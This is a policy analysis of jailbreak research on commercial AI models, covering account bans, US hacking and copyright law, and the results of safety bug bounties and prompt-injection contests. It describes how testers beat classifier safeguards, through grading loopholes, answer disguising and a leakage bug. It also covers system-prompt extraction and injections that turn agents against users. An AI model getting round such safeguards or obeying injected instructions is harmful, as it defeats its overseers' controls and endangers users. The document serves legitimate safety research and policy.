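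OpenAI's warnings in September 2024 reached a wider group. Its new o1 models worked through a problem before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Users who tried to get the models to reveal the rest reported that OpenAI had emailed them to stop or risk losing access. OpenAI's current policy bans circumventing safeguards to extract protected reasoning. The ban appears among rules against using OpenAI's models to train competitors, but it applies equally to a researcher who wants to know whether a model's hidden reasoning matches its answer.

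In October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher who had used its tools to study the software on his own Samsung television. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the researcher, known online as @log4j, published his findings on 21 October and lost his account for "Cyber Abuse" two days later, along with about $500 in credit. After other programmers protested, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied that such blocks were mostly accidental and that Codex had never banned reverse engineering. On 3 November, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

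*OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also covers reports that Anthropic's Claude Code restricted some reverse engineering.

@log4j was not jailbreaking anything, so his case shows only that enforcement can catch legitimate security work by mistake. The mistake took 11 days to correct, even though he was well known and the dispute was public. A student with few followers would have to rely on the appeal form.

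Three episodes are too few to show how often researchers lose their accounts. People who want to keep working with a developer have a reason not to complain in public, so some bans may go unreported. But bans attract far more attention than the many tests that developers ignore, so published cases may also make enforcement seem stricter than it is.

### What researchers report about holding back

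Banning one researcher can also change how others behave when they hear of it. Longpre and colleagues list several such effects, including the shift towards milder attacks. They also observe that many researchers wait to see what someone else gets away with, then do the same. Others share sensitive findings only with close contacts, or delay publishing them.

The table draws on the authors' informal conversations and does not include the number of people consulted or projects abandoned. Researchers know why they dropped their own projects, so these conversations can show that deterrence occurs, but not how common it is.

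Fear of bans only partly explains some of this behaviour. The authors attribute the preference for milder attacks to fear of both the companies and the research community, and the community's disapproval would remain even if every developer promised never to close an account. Researchers also have other reasons to test Meta's Llama models. According to the same table, rigorous research often requires a model's internal data and a version that does not change during the experiment. Downloadable models offer both, so some researchers would have chosen Llama even without the threat of bans.

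The fear is reasonable given the contracts. If a developer bans unsolicited safety testing and reserves the right to close accounts, a researcher may worry even if she doesn't know anyone who has been banned. Her response probably depends on how much she could lose. A professor with several funded projects can drop one, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on a single account could lose a year's work if she is banned.

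### The papers that appeared anyway

The main reason to doubt that the terms deter much research is that so much has been published. The safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues cites about 20 papers in one paragraph on flaws that outside researchers had found by early 2024. Its co-authors led seven of them, so people who described the fear of bans had kept publishing. Some of that work used downloadable models, but some attacked commercial ones.

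Researchers have kept testing models since then. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had found a simple prompt that got past the image safeguards of ChatGPT and Grok, SpaceXSI's chatbot. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains from the publicity, and losing an account would hurt it less than it would hurt a student.

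This record shows that the terms do not make jailbreak research on commercial models impossible. It also suggests that developers tolerate a good deal of testing that their contracts forbid. But it cannot show how many studies never began, because those studies produced no papers to count.

A rise in published papers doesn't show that the terms hardly matter, because the field can grow while fear of a ban stops the same share of teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 teams want to attack commercial models one year. Fear of a ban stops 20 of them, and the other 30 each publish a paper. Two years later, 200 teams want to do the same work, fear stops 80, and 120 publish. The number of papers has quadrupled, but the terms still stop 40% of the teams, and the number of lost studies has risen from 20 to 80.

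Published papers may also differ from those that fear prevented. If fear mostly stops researchers without institutional support, or people studying the most dangerous outputs, the published work will underrepresent them. Counting papers by subject and type of author would be more informative than a total, but cost and publishing restrictions could produce the same gaps.

### Data that would measure the effect

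Developers hold the most useful figures. Anthropic already publishes its total bans and appeals, and it could report separately how many accounts it closed for jailbreaking, how many of those users said they were doing research, how long their appeals took and how many succeeded. Adding a researcher checkbox to the appeal form would be enough to start. Some people would tick it falsely, so the company would also need to report how many claims it had checked and believed. If developers have closed only a handful of researchers' accounts and restored most of them within days, the danger to researchers is much smaller than it appears from the contracts.

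Suspension figures would not count researchers who were deterred before they sent a prompt. A survey could reach some of them if it sampled from all doctoral students and security professionals in the field, including those who don't test AI models. Respondents should list specific projects they dropped or changed in the past year and all their reasons, since cost, lack of access and ethics review can also end a project. Asking only whether they worry about bans would exaggerate the effect, because many people worry but continue their research.

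Changes in developers' rules offer another way to test for deterrence. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research in January 2024, while Google offered none. If legal risk had been deterring researchers, studies of OpenAI's models should have grown faster afterwards than studies of Google's. The comparison would have to account for the models' popularity and price, and it would measure only the fear of lawsuits. A similar test for the fear of bans would require at least one large developer to guarantee that researchers could keep their accounts while its competitors did not.

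## Can a jailbreak researcher be sued or prosecuted?

A jailbreak researcher is more likely to lose her account than to end up in court, but testers also worry about lawsuits and criminal charges. In the United States, someone who types jailbreaks into her own account probably breaks no federal hacking law, though legal scholars still consider the question open. The legal risk is higher if she returns after a ban, and much higher if she uses someone else's access.

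### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Congress had in mind "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". A person commits the main offence by taking information from a computer that she deliberately entered "without authorization", or by using it in a way that "exceeds authorized access".

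Both phrases can be read broadly. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that courts have applied the Act to any computer connected to the internet, and that the second phrase could cover a person with a valid account who sends queries to an AI system. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and companies can sue, though a company usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The Act has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes.

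For years, many courts thought that people exceeded their authorized access whenever they used a computer in a way its owner had forbidden. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how this let companies use the federal anti-hacking law against anyone who broke a website's terms of service. If courts still read the law that way, most jailbreaks of commercial models could be federal crimes, because the large developers' terms forbid them.

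Researchers challenged the broad reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They argued that the US Constitution protects harmless false speech, as *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) recounts. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington decided that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the Act. He therefore dismissed the case without ruling on the constitutional argument, and his decision did not bind other courts.

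The Supreme Court settled much of the matter a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that he had not violated the Act, because a person either may enter a given part of a computer or may not, whatever they mean to do there. It compared this to a gate that is up or down.

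A jailbreak researcher with a valid account is in a similar position, since she is allowed to use the service but uses it for a purpose its owner dislikes. But the court did not decide that only technical barriers count as gates, so a company can still argue that its contract closes off part of its service.

### Does a jailbreak open a closed gate?

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". It cites Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who took up the problem in a paper called *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

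The researcher can argue that she never went anywhere she wasn't allowed, because she only sent text to a model she was entitled to use and received text back. Similarly, a museum visitor with a ticket who talks a guide into describing a painting in the storeroom has not entered the storeroom, even if the museum told the guide not to discuss the painting.

The developer can reply that some safeguards are technical barriers. On this view, a classifier that blocks a request is more like a lock than a posted rule, and a researcher who disguises the request to get it through has defeated the lock. But the classifier refuses only particular requests, and she can still use the same model for anything else. The forbidden answer may not have existed anywhere on the developer's computers until the model wrote it, so it is hard to say which closed area she entered. The developer has a better argument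 if she extracts something it had stored and hidden.

Another part of the Act covers people who intentionally damage a computer by sending it code or commands. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the service working as before for everyone else, but a tester who overloads the service, or plants instructions that corrupt another customer's files, could violate this provision even if she was allowed to log in.

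### What the Justice Department's policy leaves out

In 2022, the Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under the same policy, breaching a website's terms of service is not enough for a charge. The policy makes federal prosecution of a good-faith tester unlikely, but it protects testers less than a change in the law would.

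The department can withdraw its policy. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could in principle prosecute tests that a researcher ran while the policy was in force. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws, or companies that want to sue.

The policy also covers only the search for security flaws. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men may struggle to call that a security flaw.

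### Section 1201 and the petition for AI research

The second American law that worries testers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to fight piracy. It forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. Because the ban could also stop lawful uses, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, studies petitions for exemptions and advises the Librarian.

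In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, among others, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. A group of academics including Klyman and Longpre also supported the request. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

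The opponents included an app developers' association and two organisations involved in copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, so a broad exemption might let people break the locks on those devices.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian did not grant it. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter called the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. She opposed the exemption mainly because section 1201 did not seem to forbid the research.

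The researchers had described three kinds of barrier, the first of which was the account. Perlmutter agreed that a password check is a classic digital lock, and that hacking one could violate section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban and signs in with its password satisfies the check, so she has not bypassed it. Most federal district courts that had considered valid passwords took the same view, even where the user had no permission to use them.

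The second barrier was the rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. A user can get past a rate limit without a key by waiting, and a program that waits before trying again is obeying the limit. The petition's supporters also mentioned switching between internet addresses. Perlmutter had little evidence on this, but she also doubted that it was circumvention.

The third was the safeguards themselves, meaning filters, hidden instructions and safety training. Under section 1201, a lock must normally require the user to supply some information or carry out some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Perlmutter found that the safeguards do not work this way, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through without any key. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same system as every other prompt and leaves the safeguard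 in place. She thought an attack that adds a string of apparently random text to a request came closest to picking a lock, but doubted that even this would qualify.

She also found no evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspensions, but it did not say it would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it. Reid Southen opened two more Midjourney accounts after his bans and finished his project, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues gave no example of a study dropped because of section 1201.

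Perlmutter concluded that researchers' real difficulty was that the developers ran the servers. An exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing an account. She thought it might also have done harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

The Register's view does not bind the courts, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises her on these petitions, disagreed with part of it. NTIA supported an exemption. It accepted her reasoning on accounts and rate limits but not on the system prompt, the hidden text in which a developer or its customer tells a model how to behave. NTIA argued that if a model's training stops it from revealing that text, a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak has circumvented a lock.

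As a fallback, NTIA asked Perlmutter to interpret Section 1201's existing exemption for good-faith security research as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The exemption also applies only if the researcher acquired the device lawfully or has the owner's permission, so it would not have helped people who test models on a developer's servers without being invited. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about exempting that kind of testing. Heavy use of a model costs its operator money, and she thought this could affect the free and cheap services that companies offer the public.

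### The 2027 exemptions

Supporters of AI research could seek an exemption again in 2026. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October the office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' evidence on 22 February 2027, and replies on 22 March 2027.

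It is not yet clear whether any of the ten classes would cover AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions classes for captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of these would help someone testing a chatbot's safeguards, but his list is incomplete. If no class covers AI research, supporters of such an exemption will probably have to wait for the following round, because the exemptions the office renews this time will last until October 2030.

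The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Gayed confirms that the security research exemption is up for renewal. It is most useful to people who test products they have bought, and it still requires permission to test anyone else's servers.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys

In December 2024, two months after Perlmutter's recommendation, Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name in a federal court in Virginia for getting past the safeguards on an image generator. Microsoft said they had stolen API keys from paying customers, written software that used the keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, and sold access to others. The software also helped users evade the filters and produce harmful images. In early 2025 Microsoft identified several of the defendants and said some of the images were fake intimate pictures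 of celebrities.

Microsoft sued under both the CFAA and section 1201. Perlmutter had found no sign that the owners of AI platforms were using section 1201 to deter research, and this case does not contradict her, because the defendants were not doing research. They ran a business using other people's accounts, and nothing suggests that they reported what they found. A court could rule for Microsoft because of the stolen keys alone, without deciding whether it is unlawful to jailbreak a model from one's own account.

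The case is still a warning to researchers who are careless about whose access they use. A prosecutor who followed the Justice Department's policy would take good intentions into account, but using a stolen key would still be unauthorized access.

### Four cases

Suppose a researcher wants to study the safeguards on a company's chatbot, and the company has made no promise to protect her. The table shows how the American laws would probably apply to four things she might do.

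| What she does | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types jailbreaks into her own account | Probably no violation, but unsettled | Probably no violation | A breach if the terms ban jailbreaking |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Serious risk | Probably no violation if she signs in normally | A breach if the terms bar banned users |
| Extracts hidden instructions or reasoning | Unsettled, and riskier than an ordinary jailbreak | The Copyright Office doubts it, but NTIA thinks extracting a system prompt qualifies | A breach if the terms ban extraction |
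| Uses someone else's key without permission | Probable violation | Doubtful, because most district courts do not count the use of a valid password | Usually a breach of the developer's terms |

In the first case, the company's best claim is for breach of contract, which does not depend on any hacking law. The company would normally have to show what the breach cost it, and a few conversations with a chatbot cost very little. A suit could still be expensive for the researcher under terms like Anthropic's, which make the user pay the company's legal fees. But suing her would attract bad publicity, and closing her account is quicker.

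If a researcher returns after a ban, the important fact under section 1201 is that she signs in with a real password, whereas under the CFAA the company's instruction to stay away may matter most.

A federal appeals court in California dealt with a similar situation in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's Facebook data with their consent. Facebook ordered it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. The court held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA from the time it received the order, but that breaking Facebook's terms would not have been a violation by itself.

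That ruling came before *Van Buren*, but a banned researcher looks more like Power Ventures than like Van Buren, who still had a valid password. She could argue that the service accepts anyone who signs up, and that an automated suspension notice is vaguer than a lawyer's letter. Southen's experience suggests companies may not bother to sue. But Perlmutter added that she was not approving of people who open new accounts.

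In the third case, the company can point to something it stored and deliberately hid. The Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that a person exceeds her authorized access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to her, such as files or folders. A system prompt fits this description better than an answer the model generates on the spot. The researcher would reply that the prompt was already part of the model's input during their conversation, and that the model repeated it when she asked. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor for allegedly extracting its system prompts this way. Its claims included violation of the CFAA and theft of trade secrets. A company may be much more willing to sue a rival than an academic, but an academic who publishes a valuable prompt could also face a trade-secret claim.

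The last case is the clearest, though it is less clear when the key is borrowed from a colleague than when it is stolen. In 2016, the same California appeals court upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates had used a current employee's password to get into his former firm's database. The employee had agreed, but the firm had already withdrawn the associates' access, and the court decided that she could not restore it. A banned researcher who borrows a labmate's key takes a similar risk. If she finds a key in public code, she can report it to the owner but should not test whether it works.

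### What a company's promise can waive

The researcher would be safer in most of these cases if the company had promised not to sue over good-faith research. If it sued anyway, she could show the court the promise and argue that she relied on it.

A well-written promise can also help a researcher who is prosecuted. The CFAA applies to access without authorization, and section 1201 applies to bypassing a digital lock without the copyright owner's authority. If the company has authorized the research in writing, the prosecutor may be unable to prove an essential part of the offence. "We will not sue you" is weaker than "we authorize this testing", because a company can decide not to sue over something it never allowed. HackerOne's AI text is one attempt to cover both.

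The company cannot give permission on behalf of anyone else. HackerOne raised this problem in the 2024 proceeding, according to U.S. Copyright Office records. A developer may welcome research on its model even though a business that runs the model on its own platform has not agreed to any. A researcher who attacks an airline's chatbot, for example, would also need the airline's permission, because the developer's promise may cover the model but not the airline's servers or its passengers' data.

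Permission also doesn't excuse acts that are crimes with or without it, such as producing sexual images of children, and it may not satisfy the law of another country. The researcher must also follow the promise's conditions. If she publishes before the agreed date, she may lose its protection, and lawyers could argue over whether her earlier tests were still authorized. The company can normally withdraw the promise for future tests, so she should keep a dated copy of the version she relied on.

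### Protection written into law

A legislature could protect researchers from prosecutors as well as from companies, but American states have not done so in their new AI laws. Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None creates a new offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

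Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems. It worried that a developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks would refuse more of their requests. The bills describe far greater harm than an authorized test would cause. Depending on the bill, it can mean more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But a developer can't tell from a single request whether an attack will do that much harm, so it may block all requests of that kind. Disclose.io presented its prediction as an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills.

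Disclose.io considers Connecticut's law the most careful about authorization. The law defines a cyberattack as access without permission, or beyond it, that corrupts data or a system or makes either less available. A security firm that tests a hospital's network with the hospital's consent is therefore not carrying out a cyberattack. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" without specifying that the access must lack permission. But even Connecticut's definition only affects which risks a developer must plan for. It does not stop the developer from refusing the firm's requests or closing its account, and it gives no defence to someone sued by a company over a jailbreak.

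The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further but covers a smaller group. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models to look for serious risks after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data or threaten anyone with what they find. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

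The promise covers both lawsuits and account closures, as Longpre and colleagues had wanted. But developers set the criteria for admitting evaluators, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak without applying first cannot count on it. Developers also cannot promise that a national prosecutor won't bring charges.

Britain and Portugal have considered changing the criminal law itself. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorized access a crime, with no defence for research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards.

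Portugal changed its law that same month so that researchers can escape punishment for unauthorized access if their only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by reporting them. They must not seek payment beyond their normal earnings, and they must report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not use methods such as phishing or overloading a service, and they have ten days after the fix to delete any data they obtained.

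Portugal's exemption, unlike a company's promise, protects a researcher even if the company never agreed to the test. But it was written for ordinary software and applies to vulnerabilities in information systems. A researcher who relied on it after jailbreaking a chatbot would have to persuade a court that a jailbreak is such a vulnerability.

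## Do paid bounties find the flaws that matter?

A company that offers a bounty authorizes people to attack its model, which removes much of the legal risk for anyone who follows the bounty's rules. The company also chooses which flaws to pay for. In 2023 OpenAI offered to pay for security holes in its products but not for jailbreaks. By July 2026 it was offering $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak, and Anthropic had run several paid trials and published the results.

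### From excluding jailbreaks to paying for them

OpenAI (2023) opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. SC Media reported 14 awards on the first day, averaging $1,287.50. The rules excluded jailbreaks and all other issues with the content of a model's answers. According to TechTarget, OpenAI's reason was that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report those problems on a separate form.

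By the summer of 2024, Anthropic was already paying for such problems through a private program with HackerOne that covered its released models. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* added a harder target, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This partly answers OpenAI's objection, because a tester can demonstrate one method against a fixed list of questions and a judge can score the result.

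### Anthropic's first two trials

About 800 people applied for the first trial, and Anthropic invited 405. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Each tester tried to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic usually gives the total effort as over 3,000 hours, the bottom of the estimated range, but the central estimate was 4,720 hours.

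An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of expected points for that question. For most of the trial, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because payment rose with the number of questions answered. That total included almost $3,000 for surveys about working hours.

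In the best reports, testers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards. They reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, or got the model to write at such length that it covered many of the expected points by accident. One report seemed to succeed on everything because a programming error let a little more text through after a classifier had flagged an answer. Real attackers could have used such an error too, so the trial did expose a serious flaw outside the classifiers.

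The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which few customers would put up with.

Anthropic then opened a second trial to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

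Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a pair, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal. It judged another borderline because its finder had fed the model parts of the last answer and reworked the method for some other questions. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and gave another $25,000 to the two entrants who had won neither, for a total of $55,000.

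### Why only the second trial had a winner

Weaker safeguards in the second trial probably explain the difference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* associates the public challenge with a version that raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, so the February testers seem to have faced a far more permissive filter. Extra effort does not explain the difference, since testers probably spent fewer hours on the second trial than on the first.

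They also got better feedback, because they could run the automatic grader on one attempt after another, whereas most testers in the first trial had a single retry. Anthropic points out that a criminal without such a grader would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

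The questions covered one subject instead of four, and anyone could enter, including people an application form might have screened out. Anthropic changed all of this at once, so we cannot tell from the two results which change allowed the winners to succeed.

Both trials set a stricter test than the danger warrants, because a method that got answers to nine of the ten questions would not have counted as a success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field. Such a method would arguably fit that definition and be very useful to someone building a weapon.

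### The later rounds

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This round was by invitation so that staff could answer each report promptly. On 22 May Anthropic moved the testers to a standing private program that began with Claude Opus 4. It also started accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums.

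In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four successive systems. They call an attack high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
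| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the older design, and 100 hours on the one against its replacement. The findings were useful because they showed that attackers had disguised answers to look harmless to a classifier that checked them without the question. Anthropic responded by building one that checks the two together.

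For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that got answers to only some of the questions, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. Testers received sample questions and scoring lists, which improved their reports. Anthropic stopped handing out general credits and excluded from its counts anyone the classifiers seldom blocked, apparently because some people had joined for the free use of Claude.

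### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began paying for universal jailbreaks in biology in July 2025 through its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). It ran a second round, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), and a third, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the third round into a permanent private program and doubled the reward.

| Round | Model | Task | Main reward |
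|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, each from a new chat | $25,000, or $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without setting off moderation | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | One prompt for five biology questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
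| July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's definition of "universal" was narrower than Anthropic's, at least in the first three rounds. Anthropic looked for a strategy that a tester could adapt a little from one question to the next. OpenAI wanted a single prompt, so a tester whose method needed a small change for each question would not have won the $25,000.

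Entry is by application or invitation. Applicants give their affiliation and experience and must already have a ChatGPT account, which could exclude a researcher whose account OpenAI has closed. Everyone signs a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a winning prompt also worked on Claude or Gemini, its finder might need OpenAI's consent to warn Anthropic or Google.

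The secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing the results. None of the four announcements gives the number of testers or mentions a winner from an earlier round. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won it, or to attract better testers.

OpenAI's work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which was not part of any bounty, is better documented. Between May and August 2025, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and some led to engineering fixes. The institute's staff met OpenAI's roughly every week and worked on specially configured versions of the systems, which bounty hunters do not normally get.

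### What OpenAI pays for other flaws

The public Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026, which excludes jailbreaks, pays much less. Quinn gives its maximum as $7,500.

OpenAI's rewards for ordinary security flaws have grown fastest. The company raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, 2025). In November 2026 it more than quadrupled the typical reward for medium, high and critical findings. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. The bonuses go to well-documented reports and returning researchers.

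OpenAI therefore offers half as much for a universal biology jailbreak as for the worst security flaw, and over six times as much as for the best entry in its safety program. A higher price does not mean a greater danger, because a company also has to consider how scarce the skill is and what the same person could earn elsewhere.

### What the February challenge paid per person

Anthropic's $55,000 divided among 339 participants comes to about $162 each. They worked about 11 hours on average, so the challenge paid roughly $15 an hour. The true rate was probably lower, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests the count leaves out everyone who failed it. The first trial paid about $519 per active tester, or $20 an hour, although nobody won.

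Four of the 339 entries shared all the prize money. Someone who thought she had a 1% chance of winning the $20,000 prize could expect $200 on average, which is poor pay for a security professional. A contest like this therefore attracts people who enjoy the puzzle, want the recognition or have good reason to think they will win. Those who joined in the first two days cannot have been drawn by money, because Anthropic had not yet announced any prizes.

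Bounties pay much better for experts who are likely to succeed. If each of the four people who broke the older classifiers in the later round received the full $25,000, they earned over $900 per hour of work they reported.

A prize for only the first finder also leaves later finders little reason to report a different method, which may exploit a different gap. Anthropic paid its two extra winners anyway, but they could not have counted on that while working. Paying for partial success, as in the first trial, gives more people a reason to report what they have.

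### Open contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents in simulated environments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered another $100,000 for using coding agents to break into computer networks.

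By August 2025 Gray Swan had awarded just over $300,000 across all its contests. In October 2026 it offered the same amount for a single contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. Contestants use prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in a web page, to turn an agent against its user. A person must operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as agents running in the software that customers use, which makes the contest more realistic than one with eight fixed questions.

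These contests are easier to enter than the biology bounties. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and invites its best performers to do paid work. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

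The public does not see most of what a contest finds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that after an earlier round, the organisers gave each developer all the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes everything. Other researchers got the testing software and only a selection of attacks, all on downloadable models. They could also ask the organisers to run the full test for them.

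Prizes can also reward repetition. The spring 2025 contest paid partly for the number of successful attacks (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025), so contestants had reason to repeat a trick that worked. Zorz (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026) reports research in which agents trained on more of these attacks became easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times. Organisers can reduce this by removing duplicates before counting attacks, as they did when they built a test set from the later contest.

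### Flaws without a price

The largest jailbreak prizes cover weapons that could kill many people. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves no reward for reporting most harms. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men can claim no advertised reward from either company's jailbreak program. OpenAI's safety program probably wouldn't pay her either, because bias seldom has the definite fix that OpenAI asks for.

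Bounty programs can cover a wider range of flaws. The OLMo contest at DEF CON accepted evidence of any systematic flaw and paid out only $7,400 in total. In 2025, some researchers proposed that developers run "flaw bounties" with a similarly broad scope.

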